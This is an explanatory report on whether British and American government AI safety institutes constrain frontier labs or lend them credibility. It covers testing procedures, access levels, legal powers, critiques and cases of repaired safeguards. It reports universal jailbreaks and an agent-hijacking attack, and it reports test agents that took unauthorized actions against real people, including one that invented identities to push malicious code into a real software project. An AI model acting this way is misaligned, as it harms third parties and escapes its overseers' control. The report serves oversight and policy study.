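# Do government AI safety institutes constrain AI labs or legitimize them? The evidence for people deciding whether to join

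## What the institutes test and what powers they have

Britain and the United States each run a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Both rely on voluntary agreements with labs, the companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab can legally refuse them access. People choosing careers in AI safety disagree about whether the testing changes what labs release or mainly lets labs say somebody has checked their models.

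Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name on 14 February 2025. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and renamed it again in 2026 to fit "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the American body receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

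UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes what the institute looks for. Its staff test whether a model can help people cause large-scale harm with chemicals, pathogens or cyberattacks. They also test whether it can carry out long tasks by itself in ways that limit human oversight, and how it affects its users, for instance by manipulating their beliefs. In addition, they test safeguards, the measures a lab adds to stop harmful use. CAISSI concentrates on national security. Through a recent partnership with CAISSI, the company Scale AI built a test of chemistry risks, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

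Both institutes do a substantial amount of testing. UK AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2025). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The figures are not directly comparable because one counts models and the other counts evaluations. Both include tests on models that were already public.

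### One evaluation, step by step

A pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its release, starts from an agreement that the lab can choose whether to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with the American institute, now called CAISI, in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the number of major American developers in voluntary testing to five. The government has some say over the terms. It renegotiated the older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

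UK AISI chooses which models it wants to test, mostly those it expects to match or beat the best existing ones. The lab decides whether the institute gets the model, in what form and for how long. The form matters because a finished product refuses many dangerous requests, which hides whether the model could have helped with them. NIST reported that developers frequently give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. Short access periods often limit testing more than the form of the model does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

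What to run in that time is the institute's decision. In its first-year account, UK AISI described a system that escalates:

- Staff begin with automated tests. Some are sets of questions, which a language model marks against rubrics that experts wrote. Others are agent tasks, in which the model works with software tools, for example to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
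- If the results look worrying or surprising, staff spend one to two weeks on manual work. They tailor prompts and tools to draw out the model's best performance, devise new attacks on its safeguards and bring in some specialists.
- A large jump in ability calls for several weeks of full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. It may also call for a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than with, say, an internet search.

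UK AISI called this its ideal, and its tools have probably become faster since. But less than a week is still enough time for little more than the automated tests.

Agent tasks also carry risks. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task staff had set. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

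After the tests, the institute decides what to tell the lab, such as which attacks broke the safeguards or which harmful requests the model answered. Government also gets the findings. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies may join the testing, and they give feedback through a group of national security experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. The lab does not get a pass mark, and UK AISI says the science is too young for a test to certify a model as safe.

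The lab then decides whether to fix what the testers found, postpone the release or go ahead regardless. NIST calls the hoped-for result "voluntary product improvements". Officials can act on the findings by warning other agencies or strengthening their own systems, but they don't control the release. The lab also controls whether a test happens and on what terms, so the institute controls only the testing itself.

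### How much access a tester gets

Charnock and colleagues sorted outside testers' access into three levels, based on how deeply testers can access the model, how much information the lab gives them and how long they have. "Black-box" access, the shallowest, lets testers only send prompts and read the responses. Testers with "white-box" access, the deepest, can also inspect and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

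| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | Time | What a tester can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, including written reasoning; versions without refusal training; filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, outline of training topics, brief statements about the lab's own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities; enough for basic assurance |
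| AL2 | Adds further training on the tester's own data, the probabilities behind each output, and the filters' responses | Adds detailed descriptions of the lab's test methods and of the settings in the released product | At least 20 business days | Abilities that prompting misses; specific weak points in safeguards; more reliable measurements |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of the model's internals and full access to its filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Dangerous abilities or behaviour that prompting misses entirely; errors in the lab's reported results |

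Testers can learn more with deeper levels of access. A tester who can train the model further on dangerous material gets a better idea of the most it could do in the wrong hands. A tester who can see the probabilities behind an answer can estimate how often a behaviour occurs without drawing thousands of samples. Access to the model's internals may expose sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose during a test.

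In practice, access is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and known vulnerabilities, which Charnock and colleagues count as AL2. But UK AISI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less, which falls well short of even AL1. The 20-business-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the public record up to January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no lab that had given outside testers more than 20 business days, and no outside test with white-box access to a model whose internals the developer keeps private.

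Labs have reasons to limit testers' access. Deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising testers takes staff time. A long test can also end up covering a different version from the one released, because the lab may keep changing the model until release. Charnock and colleagues think existing technical and legal protections can address most of these problems, and that labs could offer AL2 today.

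When testers have little time or access, the flaws they find are still real, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe. If they break a safeguard on their third day, the lab has something to repair, however little else they saw. A month of deeper testing might still find flaws that three days of testing missed.

### Formal powers

UK AISI cannot block a release or compel a lab to hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator". It lists the lack of statutory powers over model access, and over deployment, among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It also notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees no action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. A power to block would matter most in these disagreements,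 and without it the company's view prevails.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observed in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation would change this. Meanwhile, the institute depends on the labs' goodwill. It also depends on Washington's, since the White House asked labs to withhold new models from it for a time in September 2026. Ministers do not want such a law. The business secretary rejected compulsory independent testing in December, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The institute is not asking for a law either, and wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published in October, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It hopes to work out good practice with them, which could later feed into formal technical standards.

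The American position is similar, but the process is more elaborate. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a review window for models with advanced hacking abilities. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) describes the process. Agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. A developer may ask whether its model crosses the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If the model does, the developer may give federal testers up to 30 days with it before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer doesn't have to wait out the 30 days or get anyone's approval to launch. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had completed the framework by early August and that it was still voluntary.

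The order's window is at most thirty days, or about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum that the European code recommends. The order also excludes chemical and biological risks from the window. The only real decision it gives to government is whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA makes that decision, not CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this design because the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check.

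CAISSI's guidance is just as optional. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for handling incidents in which AI agents escape control (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026).

A body without legal powers can still influence labs. Tech Times suggested that taking part in federal testing could win a lab credibility with government agencies, banks and operators of critical infrastructure. That gives labs a reason to cooperate, but it also lets them use the test as a selling point whether or not they changed anything in the product.

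### What would count as constraint, and what as legitimation

Testing constrains a lab when somebody does something because of a finding that they would not otherwise have done. Four kinds of event would qualify:

- A lab repairs a safeguard that the testers broke. The evidence is strongest when the lab or the institute names both the flaw and the fix, and when the lab's own staff had missed it.
- A lab delays a release or narrows it, for example to a few vetted customers. Delays are hard to see from outside. NIST mentioned that CAISI had tested advanced models that "remain unreleased", but they may simply have been on schedule.
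- A government acts on a finding, say by securing its own networks before a model with strong hacking skills comes out. This counts even if the lab changes nothing, because the release then does less damage.
- A legislature passes a law that draws on the institute's work. This is the slowest route, and the only one that could end the dependence on goodwill.

Testing legitimizes a lab when it makes the lab or its product look safer than the test can show. One way this happens is that a lab cites a government test as proof of safety. A lab can harmlessly report that an institute found flaws and that it fixed them, but "the institute tested it, so it is safe" claims a certification that UK AISI says it cannot give. Testing can also replace regulation, if politicians point to the voluntary tests instead of legislating. Narayan's answer to Parliament is a small example of how this might look.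 Asked to assess the effects of making pre-deployment testing mandatory, the minister described the voluntary testing already under way. He did not claim that this made a law unnecessary, so the exchange is at most a hint. Stronger evidence would have to show that a law was likely and that the testing helped to stop it.

A single evaluation can both constrain a lab and legitimize it. The lab may repair a filter in response, then quote the institute in its launch announcement. Sorting institutes into good and bad ones is therefore of little use to someone with a job offer from UK AISI or CAISI. They need to know how often the institute's work has led to changes like that repair, and how much legitimacy it has given labs. They also need to consider whether their own work in that post would lead to a repair, a delay or a government decision that would not otherwise have happened.

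## The arguments that testing gives labs cover, and the replies

The fullest case against outside testing of AI models is Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Alfour thinks such testing does harm, deserves no further investment and should perhaps stop altogether. He draws most of his examples from UK AISI and two nonprofit testers, METR and Apollo Research.

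Alfour discloses that he has a stake in the argument. He advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and has drafted a law for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. He also originated the group's plan for warning lawmakers about human extinction, as he wrote in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). His essay on testing ends by recommending ControlAI, or campaigning like it, as a better use of testers' time and funders' money. His stake doesn't make him wrong about testing, but he asks whether testing has ever stopped a release without asking the same about campaigning.

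### Testing without a law behind it

Alfour starts from Apollo Research's theory of change, a document explaining how it expects its tests to reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action when an audit found something worrying. Alfour objects that no such regulations exist, so a tester who finds a dangerous ability can only report it to a company that is free to ignore it. He adds that, as far as he knows, outside testing has never delayed or constrained a release, a claim that can be checked against the record of individual models.

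In the comments under Alfour's essay, a commenter called GenericModel replied that regulations do exist, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and laws in Texas and South Korea. GenericModel believed that evaluators had often helped to pass them. Alfour was too sweeping about audits, since the EU's code of practice, as another commenter noted, calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks.

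Alfour was closer to the truth about action. Nobody in the discussion named a law that makes a lab hold back a model because of something UK AISI or its American counterpart found. The EU Act comes nearest to what Apollo assumed, since it lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model that poses serious risks, but neither institute tests under that law. Even Narayan, the AI minister, has given evidence that supports Alfour. He told MPs in July 2026 that to his knowledge no country, "certainly outside the United States", gets models before release because a statute requires it, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Access in the United States is also voluntary.

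Testing can still be useful without a law, since a lab can fix a flaw without being ordered to, and officials can protect their own networks. Two commenters also argued that the testers have to come before a law. One wrote that any law constraining AI companies needs a means of enforcement, and that such a law will be easier to pass if it only has to make an existing arrangement compulsory. The other called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because legislators struggle to write a rule before anyone has worked out the technical details. They could instead create a broad agency to work out the details later, but this takes more political will, and the agency may get bogged down.

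Alfour's more serious charge is that testing draws people and money away from campaigning for the law that testing depends on. His evidence for this empirical claim is thin. He points to the prominence of testing within AI safety and to testers' silence on extinction, a word that returned no results when he searched UK AISI's website through Google. The search is evidence of what the institute avoids saying in public, but not of whether its staff would otherwise have campaigned for a law, or done it well. One commenter suggested that testing might crowd out campaigning because testers need a culture that gets along with labs, and that culture makes them worse allies for regulation. The commenter noted that Alfour hadn't made this connection himself.

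The trade-off is clearer for an individual choosing a job, because someone who could either build cyber tests or persuade legislators gives up one by doing the other. Many engineers don't have that choice, though.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has the narrower complaint that no scientific result will replace advocacy. People once believed that test results would shock lawmakers into action, she wrote in an exchange quoted in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, but findings have to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that experts also use evaluations to keep track of what AI can do. They can both be right, but on Elmore's view a government tester still needs somebody to take its findings to legislators and ask for something specific.

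### Who has to prove what

In 2023 leading AI experts warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Since they disagree about most other things, including how likely this is and how to prevent it, Alfour thinks companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone before they continue. He argues that outside testing reverses this burden of proof, because a company may carry on until a third party shows that a particular model is dangerous.

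UK AISI acknowledges that it cannot certify a model as safe, which strengthens his argument. If only evidence of danger can count against a release, and the tests can easily miss dangers, then every gap in the testing helps the lab.

GenericModel sympathised but thought Alfour had misplaced the cause. In common-law countries people may sell a product until legislators decide otherwise, so the burden of proof already lay with the public. The commenter compared AI with American drugs. At first anyone could sell anything, regulation then grew in stages, and in 1962 Congress made manufacturers prove that a drug was both safe and effective. (They had in fact had to submit evidence of safety since 1938. The 1962 law added effectiveness.)

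The comparison supports the idea of building up by stages, but both drug laws followed disasters in which medicines killed or maimed people. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that a catastrophe isn't logically necessary for a change in policy, but historically one often comes first. He thought too few people were drafting rules that a government could adopt immediately after a catastrophe. A testing institute would help with that work only if it also wrote down what actions its test results should trigger.

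Alfour is wrong that testing moved the burden of proof, because labs could already release what they liked before either institute existed. A weaker version of his claim holds up, which is that testing may make people more comfortable with leaving the burden where it is. Test results can't settle where the burden should lie, because that is a question of values.

One commenter under his essay explained how that might happen. Suppose a tester tells an official who knows little about AI that a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe. Testers see this as cooperatively explaining facts, which nobody should regret hearing. But the official relaxes, and a few years later wishes somebody had pushed harder. The commenter admitted that this reasoning is a poor basis for deciding what to tell people. A government tester who followed it would withhold accurate good news, and the tester's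 alarming news would soon lose its value too.

Alarming test results can also lead people to take evaluations less seriously. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's late-2024 model o1 was new, the policy writer Anton Leicht worried that labs were releasing models alongside disturbing test results that changed nothing. If the results showed real danger, he argued, the testers should have demanded a halt. If they only showed where the technology was heading, the dramatic headlines were false alarms. Either way, he thought, people get used to ignoring evaluations, and opponents of regulation can later say that the testers worried about o1 too and nothing happened. He wanted somebody, not necessarily the testers, to turn each set of results into a plain recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this" to "release without limits".

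There is little evidence for either mechanism. Nobody in these exchanges measured what officials believed before and after reading a test report. Leicht's mechanism is easier to check, since one could count how often a worrying result led a lab to change a release.

### Testers who need the labs' permission

Alfour's best-supported charge is that the testers depend on the companies they test. Labs decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. He quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive said nothing METR had done up to then amounted to meaningful oversight, partly because its agreements gave it no formal authority to raise an alarm. UK AISI announces partnerships with companies such as Google DeepMind and the voice-synthesis firm ElevenLabs. Unnamed insiders told Alfour they couldn't publicly criticise AI companies without losing access.

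The last claim, about the fear of losing access, matters most, but it is hearsay. It is plausible because a lab can legally refuse access to a tester it dislikes. But the insiders may have worked for any of the organisations he criticises. A government institute may also have less to fear, since it has ministers' backing and labs don't fund it. GenericModel, who disputed most of the essay, called this fear a much better criticism than the ones about personal ties.

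The essay describes those ties at length. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The American institute's head of safety had worked at OpenAI and once shared a house with the chief executive of Anthropic. Alfour fears that testers with this background will share the labs' blind spots and hesitate to embarrass friends or offend a future employer.

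GenericModel answered that few people understand these systems, that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street and lose staff to it, and that it would be fairer to criticise the testers' decisions. Another commenter noted that the shared house was nine years ago and called the remark innuendo. A third sided with Alfour, arguing that people who all belong to one social circle may not notice what they take for granted, and that a competent testing group from outside it would be a very good thing.

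The career histories are public, but we can only guess how they affect the testing, and nobody in the discussion named a finding that an institute softened or withheld for a friend. Institutes hire from labs because expertise is scarce, but that doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An institute could limit the conflict with rules about who works on which company's model and how soon a tester may go to work for a lab.

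Leicht also pointed out that many private testing groups share funders with the policy organisations that lobby for more testing, so opponents can portray the lobbying as self-interested. To fix this, he wanted bodies with no stake in the testing business, such as government institutes, to commission the tests.

### Safety-washing

Alfour fears a kind of safety-washing, which means presenting a company or product as safer than it is by pointing to safety activity that changes little. The word comes from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined after reading hotel notices that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. By early 2023, people in AI safety were using "safety-washing" to describe labs that picked whichever safety problem was convenient, or that publicised a safety team but gave it no power. They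 mainly worried that a company that could get credit for safety with little effort would have less reason to do serious safety work.

A good objection to the term "safety-washing" is that researchers don't agree on what adequate AI safety would involve, whereas a company's carbon emissions are measurable. People can therefore use the term to attack anyone who works on a different part of the problem. A team that reduces a chatbot's hateful output makes AI safer in one sense, even if it does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

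The objection has less force for government testing, because people can compare what a lab says about a test with what the tester said, whatever theory of safety they hold. It is harder to judge a lab that reports the test accurately and still benefits from the government's name.

Reich, who had worked at the institute, described that benefit. He said voluntary testing suits the companies because they can credibly claim that they are "not grading our own homework". If an AI disaster happened, they could also point to tests backed by the authority of the US government, which might limit their liability. He hadn't taken part in the negotiations, but he doubted that they had been difficult. To his knowledge, no company had left the arrangement by the time he left the institute, which is what one would expect if it put little burden on them. Reich often worried that the public would think the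 institute certified AI as safe, and its staff were careful to say that it didn't.

### What a tester without powers is for

Reich nevertheless thought the institute was worth having. Its purpose was to inform policymakers. For example, a legislature could order labs to watermark AI-generated content, but nobody could enforce the order until experts agreed on a technical standard. He thought companies' own "red teaming" was so immature that each firm made up its own practice and published it under that name. He wanted the institute to turn red teaming into tests that others could repeat.

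Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, reached a similar conclusion even though he distrusts most AI regulation. In early 2025, mass dismissals of recently hired federal staff threatened the institute, and in *On the US AI Safety Institute* he urged the Trump administration to keep it and increase its funding. He thought the government plainly needed to know whether new models could help somebody make a pathogen or attack computer networks. Most of his usual objections to such bodies didn't apply because the institute had no regulatory powers.

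Ball also saw a use for testing beyond catastrophic risks. He imagined a hospital's technology chief who wants to buy an AI system for patient records. The state regulator's guidance amounts to an instruction to do a good job and write a report about it, but neither the hospital nor the regulator knows what a good job is. Tests that measure how reliably a system does the work would let the hospital choose with more confidence and let the regulator replace paperwork with a specific requirement.

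So Ball values a tester's lack of powers, which Alfour considers a fatal flaw. A tester without powers can keep the support of people who would fight a regulator, and this may be why an American institute survived the change of government. If so, its survival is weak evidence that it constrains anyone. Ball's argument does support the commenters who said that measurement has to come before workable rules, but he did not promise that the rules would follow.

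### Has testing brought a law closer?

Britain is a fair place to check because it has the better-funded institute and Parliament argued about compulsory testing for much of 2026. A law was once a real prospect there, as Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. But the King's Speech of May 2026, which announced 37 bills, contained no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

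Lawmakers cite the institute's work when they press the government to do more. At the July hearing of the Business and Trade Committee, the MP Charlie Maynard listed tests that UK AISI could not finish properly, including one on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that produced only interim results. He also quoted a government report, written with the institute's help, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. In May, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Narayan that the institute's tests had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. The institute mainly looks for other dangers, so her example is stronger evidence about the scope of its tests than about its lack of powers.

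Outside Parliament, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, praised UK AISI's technical capacity but complained that nothing connected that capacity to regulatory action. The institute wanted a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

The institute's accidents have added to the pressure. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in 122 test runs over four days in July, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent built on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried, but failed, to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face,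 a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. A committee then asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Ministers cite the same institute in reply. In February Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan at the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. He answered that the institute assesses models before release and helps labs reduce the risks, and that this, combined with enforcing existing law afterwards, was "an appropriate starting position" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, transcript, 2026). In April Narayan told Parliament in writing that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment.

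He was most explicit in July, when he told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain had gained its access through "state capacity" rather than legislation, and asked why it would switch from a method that worked. He did not rule out a law. When Maynard pressed him, he conceded that Britain cannot stop a release.

This is much better evidence for Alfour than the written answer of October 2025, in which Narayan only described the voluntary tests. Here a minister argued against replacing voluntary testing because it had succeeded. It still doesn't show that testing prevented the law. Narayan had other reasons, including that the American labs are not based in Britain, that no British statute reaches the open models coming out of China, and that the government prefers to regulate AI where people use it. A government that wanted to avoid a fight with Washington or the labs could have dropped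 the manifesto promise even without an institute to point to. Reich explained why labs would find voluntary testing useful for arguing against a bill, but he gave no example of a lab doing so.

Legislators also have to hear about testing if it is to inform them and so lead to a law. In January Narayan declined to tell Parliament which recent models the institute had received early, saying that the government gives no "running commentary". In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee considered the institute's evidence central to its inquiry.

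American legislators have also proposed binding tests, though not always with the existing testers in charge. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid companies to deploy the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. The bill would put the programme in the Department of Energy, although the Commerce Department already had a body that tested such models. This is some evidence against the hope that lawmakers will make the present arrangement compulsory, though experienced testers could move to a new agency and take their methods with them.

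The US government can also compel labs to act, even without a testing law. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts how, in June 2026, the government restricted foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, citing national security and a disputed flaw in the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers. Ten days before the restriction, the White House had published an order that kept testing voluntary.

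## What happened to models and releases after government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both fixed safeguards that government testers broke, in some cases before launch. But nobody has publicly traced a postponed or narrowed release to something that UK AISI or its American counterpart found. Alfour wrote that, as far as he knew, outside testing had never delayed or constrained a release. He overlooked the fixes, but he may well be right that testing by these two institutes has never delayed one. The US government once restricted a model because of an outside finding, which came from Amazon rather than either institute.

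### Repaired safeguards

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections would keep attackers from using the flaws. Then they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

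This is a clear case of testing leading to a repair, because OpenAI described both the problem and the fix, and its own staff had evidently missed the flaws. But CAISI found the flaws in the version that customers were already using. Its access before the launch had mainly helped it understand how the product was built. The repair therefore protected users but did not delay a release.

In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the OpenAI safeguards that were supposed to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. The work was not tied to any one launch, and the two teams met roughly once a week through the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. In that time UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by making engineering fixes, some by changing how it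 enforced its rules, and some by retraining its filters. It didn't say how long the fixes took or whether it had fixed every weakness.

UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the testing, its staff needed sophisticated techniques to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards for a wide range of requests. They also set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first. UK AISI's share of the improvement is harder to judge, because OpenAI's other tests of these safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. The institute also had help that real attackers don't get, such as access to the monitoring system's written reasoning, so attackers might never have exploited some of the weaknesses it found.

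Both institutes tested Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several kinds of weakness, some before launch and some after. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one universal jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Restructuring is a bigger concession than patching, but Anthropic didn't say how long the repairs took or how many flaws there were in total, and it was still working on at least one of them.

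The labs supplied nearly all of this detail. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the two companies' posts, and so does NIST, which credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". Everyone involved had a reason to present the collaboration as a success, but a company has little to gain from inventing a vulnerability in its own product, so the fixes are probably real.

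UK AISI's red team tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI could report that it hadn't completed this check, but unlike a regulator, it couldn't make OpenAI wait for it.

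The red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot (probably the same model), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say pre-deployment tests found "dozens" of vulnerabilities. Most of these models are available to the public, so a serious gap is not enough to stop a launch.

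UK AISI's findings have also changed how Anthropic runs tests. Of the 19 unauthorised actions the institute recorded in July 2026, eWeek attributed 17 to agents running on Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. These changes applied to the conditions of testing, and Anthropic continued to offer the model to approved customers.

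### Releases that somebody slowed or narrowed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, so the published results can't have prompted the decision. The institute may have told Anthropic something privately before then, but neither has said so.

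Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on the institute's hardest set of separate hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic had not released Mythos publicly, so the scores alone can't explain the labs' decisions. The labs may have differed in how much they trusted their safeguards, which these tasks do not measure.

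The strongest counterexample to Alfour is the restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic released it on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restricted foreign nationals' access to both models, as RUSI recounts. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

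Anthropic's own tests suggested that the government had overreacted. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company still trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

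An outside finding had therefore taken a model off the market for more than two weeks and forced a repair. But the finding came from another company, and the government's power to act on it came from export law. CAISI's known role was to check the repair, which helped the model return. Before the launch, the US government and UK AISI had both helped attack Fable 5's safeguards, and no one had stopped the release. Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the president's June order had set up no approval process. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, criticising this as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

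While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. This was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of conversations with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Officials there were worried about hacking, which CAISI tests for, and may have seen CAISI's results. But Stan doesn't cite a test result from CAISI or anyone else as the reason for the request.

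In November Anthropic also announced a delay, postponing a new model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" such a model needed. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said the release might be delayed further if progress was still unsatisfactory in January. The standard was Anthropic's own, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) does not mention an institute's finding behind the decision. Amodei suggested that a new law could let CAISSI decide when a pause in training is warranted, which would give the American testers far more power than they have now.

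### How Britain lost access and got it back

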